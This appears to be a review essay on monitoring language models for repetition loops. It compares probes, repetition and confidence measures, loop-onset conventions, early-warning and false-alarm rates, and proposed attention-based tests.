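De Negri and colleagues conclude that measures of text repetition and confidence warn little better than random alarms, if at all. This is true of the first figures, but those measure only the timing of alarms that go off. A monitor could pick out the responses that will loop, raise its alarm at an arbitrary moment in each, and look no better than chance. Random alarms caught only about a third of the loops. Counting all loops, the measure of repetition over a long window gave advance warning about three and a half times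 as often as random alarms did.

Some loops therefore seem to develop from text that was already unusually repetitive. This fits the higher loop rates on prompts for lists and tables, though response length alone may also raise the measured loop rate.

Among alarms that went off, those based on confidence came before the onset of a loop less than half as often as random ones. Counting all loops, confidence gave advance warning about as often as chance. A model apparently doesn't become steadily more certain as a loop approaches, which agrees with Duan and colleagues' observation that entropy fell abruptly where verbatim repetition began.

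The probes are still far from ready for practical use. In 1,000 Llama responses, with loops as frequent as in the main test, the frozen probe would warn of about 46 loops in advance and raise about 50 false alarms. For Apertus, which loops less often, the numbers are 21 and 54.

### A coming loop or a long response?

In two of the models, the frozen probe flagged tokens more often just before a loop began than earlier in the response. In Apertus, it flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before the onset and 6% of earlier ones. In Llama, it flagged 9% and 3%. This suggests that these probes had learned more than how to recognise hard prompts, which might have produced the same rate throughout a response. In Mistral, the rate was slightly lower just before the onset (3%) than earlier (5%), so its flags gave no sign of an approaching loop.

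Response length could explain part of the rise. The probes also flagged healthy responses more often as the responses got longer, and in Apertus and Llama the typical loop begins after a healthy response would have ended. A probe could therefore predict loops fairly well just by tracking how much the model has written.

The study's length rule can't be used to test this, because it fires only at the limit. A better comparison would be an alarm that goes off at a fixed earlier token, chosen so that only 5% of healthy responses reach it. De Negri and colleagues didn't try one.

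They also trained probes together with small adjustments to the layers below, which made an approaching loop easier to detect. At the same layer in Apertus, these adapted probes flagged 52% of the last 256 tokens before a loop, compared with 19% without the adjustments. But they also flagged 35% of the tokens before that, and the early-warning rate rose by only four percentage points. In Apertus, the extra flags were more common long before a loop than at any of the first 2,048 positions of healthy responses, which suggests that responses that end in loops differ from healthy ones early on. In Llama, long healthy responses were eventually flagged just as often.

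On programming and medical questions from sources not used in training, the frozen probes' early-warning rates fell to 46% for Apertus, 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. The signal may not have weakened, however, because the same thresholds were far stricter on these questions than intended, with only 0.3% of healthy responses triggering an alarm. Early-warning rates on the original sources were similar (43%, 18% and 8%) when the thresholds allowed false alarms on 1% of healthy responses.

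### How the choice of onset changes the warning time

Suppose a model writes a 50-token sentence over and over, starting at token 1,000, and an alarm goes off at token 1,030. Whether the alarm came before the loop depends on how we define the loop's start. The table shows where the loop starts under four conventions. The last two come from studies that use them to decide whether a response is looping, not where the loop starts, so placing the start where the condition is first met is an assumption.

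| Where the loop begins | Onset | The alarm is |
|---|---|---|
| First occurrence of the passage (De Negri and colleagues) | 1,000 | 30 tokens late |
| Second occurrence (Hiraoka and Inui) | 1,050 | 20 tokens early |
| After eight repetitions (Zheng and colleagues) | 1,400 | 370 tokens early |
| When a 30-token sequence has occurred 20 times (Pipis and colleagues) | about 1,980 | about 950 tokens early |

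A detector can require a long repetition before counting it as a loop and still find roughly where the repetition started. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) counts a loop only if it covers at least 2,000 characters and three complete cycles. Its detector follows the pattern backwards from the end of the text until the pattern breaks, which gives the approximate start.

These differences mean that published warning times are not directly comparable. Duan and colleagues' detector had an average lead of 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, many times longer than that of the frozen probes. But they measured to the start of verbatim repetition, when the model was already repeating similar ideas. Their average also leaves out alarms that came too late, while De Negri and colleagues' median includes them.

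Labelling mistakes have the same effect. In ten Apertus responses, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the human reviewers did. An alarm between those two points would have counted as a warning even though the loop had already started. On the sources kept out of training, the reviewers' corrections changed the frozen probe's median alarm for Apertus from 68 tokens before the onset to 33 tokens after it. That sample contained only about two dozen loops.

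### Recognising a loop that has already started

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, built a monitor to detect repetition after it has begun rather than predict it. The monitor splits a model's reasoning at blank lines and applies a linear classifier to the final-layer vector at each break. To label the training data, the researchers looked for chunks nearly identical in meaning to one of the previous hundred, and marked everything from the first run of such chunks onwards as "word salad".

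On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with greedy decoding, the classifier labeled 90% to 94% of chunks correctly. In one example, the model's output repeatedly expressed doubt about the sum of 6,270 and 3,737. The score was close to zero when the doubt first appeared, 0.00004 when it was restated 46 chunks later, and 1.0 after many more repetitions. These scores support the reading that the internal vectors reflect how much the text has repeated, which is a more modest claim than Xie and colleagues' description of the models as "self-aware" when trapped. Because the signal grows with the number of copies, it may well be a result of the loop.

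Detecting a loop after it has begun can still shorten responses considerably. The program stops the model after two flagged chunks in a row, or five if they are very short. It then removes the latest chunk and adds a sentence that prompts a fresh attempt. On graduate-level science questions with greedy decoding, this cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average response from 12,974 to 6,027 tokens, while accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. *LoopGuard* also acts only once a loop is under way.

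### Predicting failure from the first few hundred tokens

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection*, tried to predict much earlier whether a model would get stuck. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 competition maths problems with greedy decoding and trained probes on its internal vectors between tokens 50 and 300. The model failed to finish its reasoning within 10,000 tokens on 76 of the problems.

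At token 150, the probe on the best of 28 layers had an AUROC of 0.608. In a separate test with a middle layer, the probes beat simple measures of repetition and uncertainty by 0.035 on average, which could be chance (*p* = 0.063). The method also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, which makes weak results look better.

Problem difficulty alone might predict as much. In an earlier run on the same problems, the hardest third, problems 11 to 15 of each exam, accounted for 41 of the 87 unfinished responses and 18 of the 113 finished ones. A rule based only on whether a problem was in this group would have an AUROC of about 0.66. The probe may therefore have detected difficulty, which could make a loop more likely without being part of how the loop starts.

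Oladri and colleagues suggest that a probe at token 50 could flag a failing response 4,000 to 9,000 tokens before the failure becomes clear. They didn't record where loops began, so this range is the distance to the end of the token budget. Some of the unfinished responses may also have been long attempts that never repeated themselves.

### Attention remains untested

None of the monitors that De Negri and colleagues compared uses attention as an input. Their probes show that a model's internal vectors contain information about a coming loop, but those vectors combine the outputs of attention heads and feed-forward networks from every layer up to the probed one, so the signal could come from either. Zhang and colleagues found an attention-based signal before repetition began, but mostly in loops they had provoked, and without a fixed limit on false alarms.

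PREWARN needs only a score for every token, so it could test attention directly. One possible score is how strongly induction heads promote the next token, which avoids the problem of a repeated region that keeps growing. If this score rose only after the first occurrence of the passage, but the probe on internal vectors had already raised its alarm, the early signal probably wouldn't come from copying.

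If both rose early, researchers would still have to intervene to test whether the induction heads help cause loops. From the alarm onward, they could weaken the induction heads in some responses and the same number of randomly chosen heads in others, then compare how many loops follow. De Negri and colleagues haven't yet used their alarms to trigger any intervention.
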